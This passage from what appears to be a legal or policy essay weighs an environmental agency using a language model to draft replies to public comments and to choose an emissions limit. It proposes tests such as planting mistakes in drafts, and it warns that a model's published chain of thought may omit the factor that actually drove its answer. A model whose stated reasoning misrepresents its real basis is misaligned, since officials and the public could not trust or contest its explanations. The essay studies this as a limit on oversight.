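Suppose the model also drafts the response to each objection, and an official checks the draft and adopts it. According to Mondaq's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence*, one EPA regional office is piloting a tool that summarises comments and drafts responses. The EPA says the tool is not the "principal basis" for decisions and so does not count it as high-impact, the category with the strictest federal testing requirements.

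A manufacturer writes that no filter can meet the solvent limit, and the model drafts a reply that three plants already meet it. If the official finds the three plants in the record and confirms that their emissions are within the limit, the evidence supports the reply, regardless of why the model wrote it. The agency can disclose and defend the assumptions in the adopted text as it would if a junior colleague had drafted it. It could still defend the reply if the vendor retired the model or hid its chain of thought.

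Validation becomes harder because an objection can have many acceptable replies. Experts could count unsupported claims and ignored points in a sample of drafts. But the public will see the text after an official has checked it, so the agency needs to test the official and the model together. It could plant 40 mistakes in 400 drafts before the officials see them. If the officials correct 26, the other 14, or 35%, would have reached the final document.

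The same test provides evidence of agency responsibility, the hardest demand to meet here. A signature does not show whether the official thought about the reply. Ascher and Lewis warn that if an agency approves a model's text without real review, a court may find its reasons contrived, as one did in the census case.

Reading a draft can also shape an official's view before she has formed her own. Najera and colleagues had one person label 40 comments and then look at the models' labels. The person then changed 21 labels, and 12 of the new ones matched a theme a model had suggested. Some of these changes may have been improvements, and a single reader is weak evidence. Still, officials could write down their own answer to an important objection before they open the draft, which would give the agency a record of independent judgment.

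### When the model picks the standard

Finally, suppose the agency gives the model the whole record and asks it to choose a limit of 50, 40 or 30 parts per million. The model picks 40. The agency adopts that figure and publishes the model's chain of thought as its explanation.

The agency has no set of right answers to validate the choice against, as in Coglianese's example of the ozone standard. It could check only the model's arithmetic and citations.

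Running the prompt again makes the explanation less convincing. Suppose the model is run 50 times, and its answer is 40 parts per million in 31 runs, 50 parts per million in 15 and 30 parts per million in 4. Each run produces its own chain of thought, and those that support 50 parts per million may read just as well as those that support 40. If the agency publishes one chain of thought that supports 40, it has explained one run but given no reason to reject the answers from the 19 runs that disagreed.

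The published reasoning may also omit the factor that determined the model's answer, as the one-sentence reasons usually did when the affiliation changed. Officials sorting comments can correct such an error by reading the comment. But if the chain of thought is the only stated basis for the limit, a manufacturer might spend months disputing cost figures that had no effect on the choice of limit. If the vendor supplied only a summary of the reasoning, the agency would not have the explanation it meant to rely on.

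Some evidence also suggests that models raise a narrower range of points about proposed rules than the public does. When Spangher and colleagues asked models how a rule should change, only 18 to 30% of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. Most models' feedback agreed with labour unions least often. Giving the model the actual comments should help, but officials would still have to check that it had not ignored an important aspect of the problem, one of the errors listed in *State Farm*.

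| Demand | Model finds objections | Model drafts reasons | Model picks the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed assumptions | Met by a method statement | Met if the official identifies the assumptions in the draft | Doubtful, because the reasoning may omit them |
| Analytic defence | Met by retests, once the agency deals with affiliation | Met by evidence the official has checked | Weak, because reruns show how the choice varies and not why it is right |
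| Validation | Met overall by the expert sample; uncertain for attachments | Possible with planted mistakes | No right answers to test against |
| Fit | Met for these comments | Needs testing on each type of objection | No set of comparable decisions |
| Stated limits | Met by published error rates | Met if the agency measures the mistakes that remain | Only the model's own account of its uncertainty |
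| Agency responsibility | Weak for comments nobody reads | Depends on how well officials check | Not met |

A more detailed or more faithful chain of thought would not change the last entry. Under *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the agency must remain responsible for the policy decision, and here officials have only accepted the result. They could fix this by comparing the three limits themselves, using the model's reasoning as a list of points to check. They could then publish their own analysis as the explanation instead of the chain of thought.
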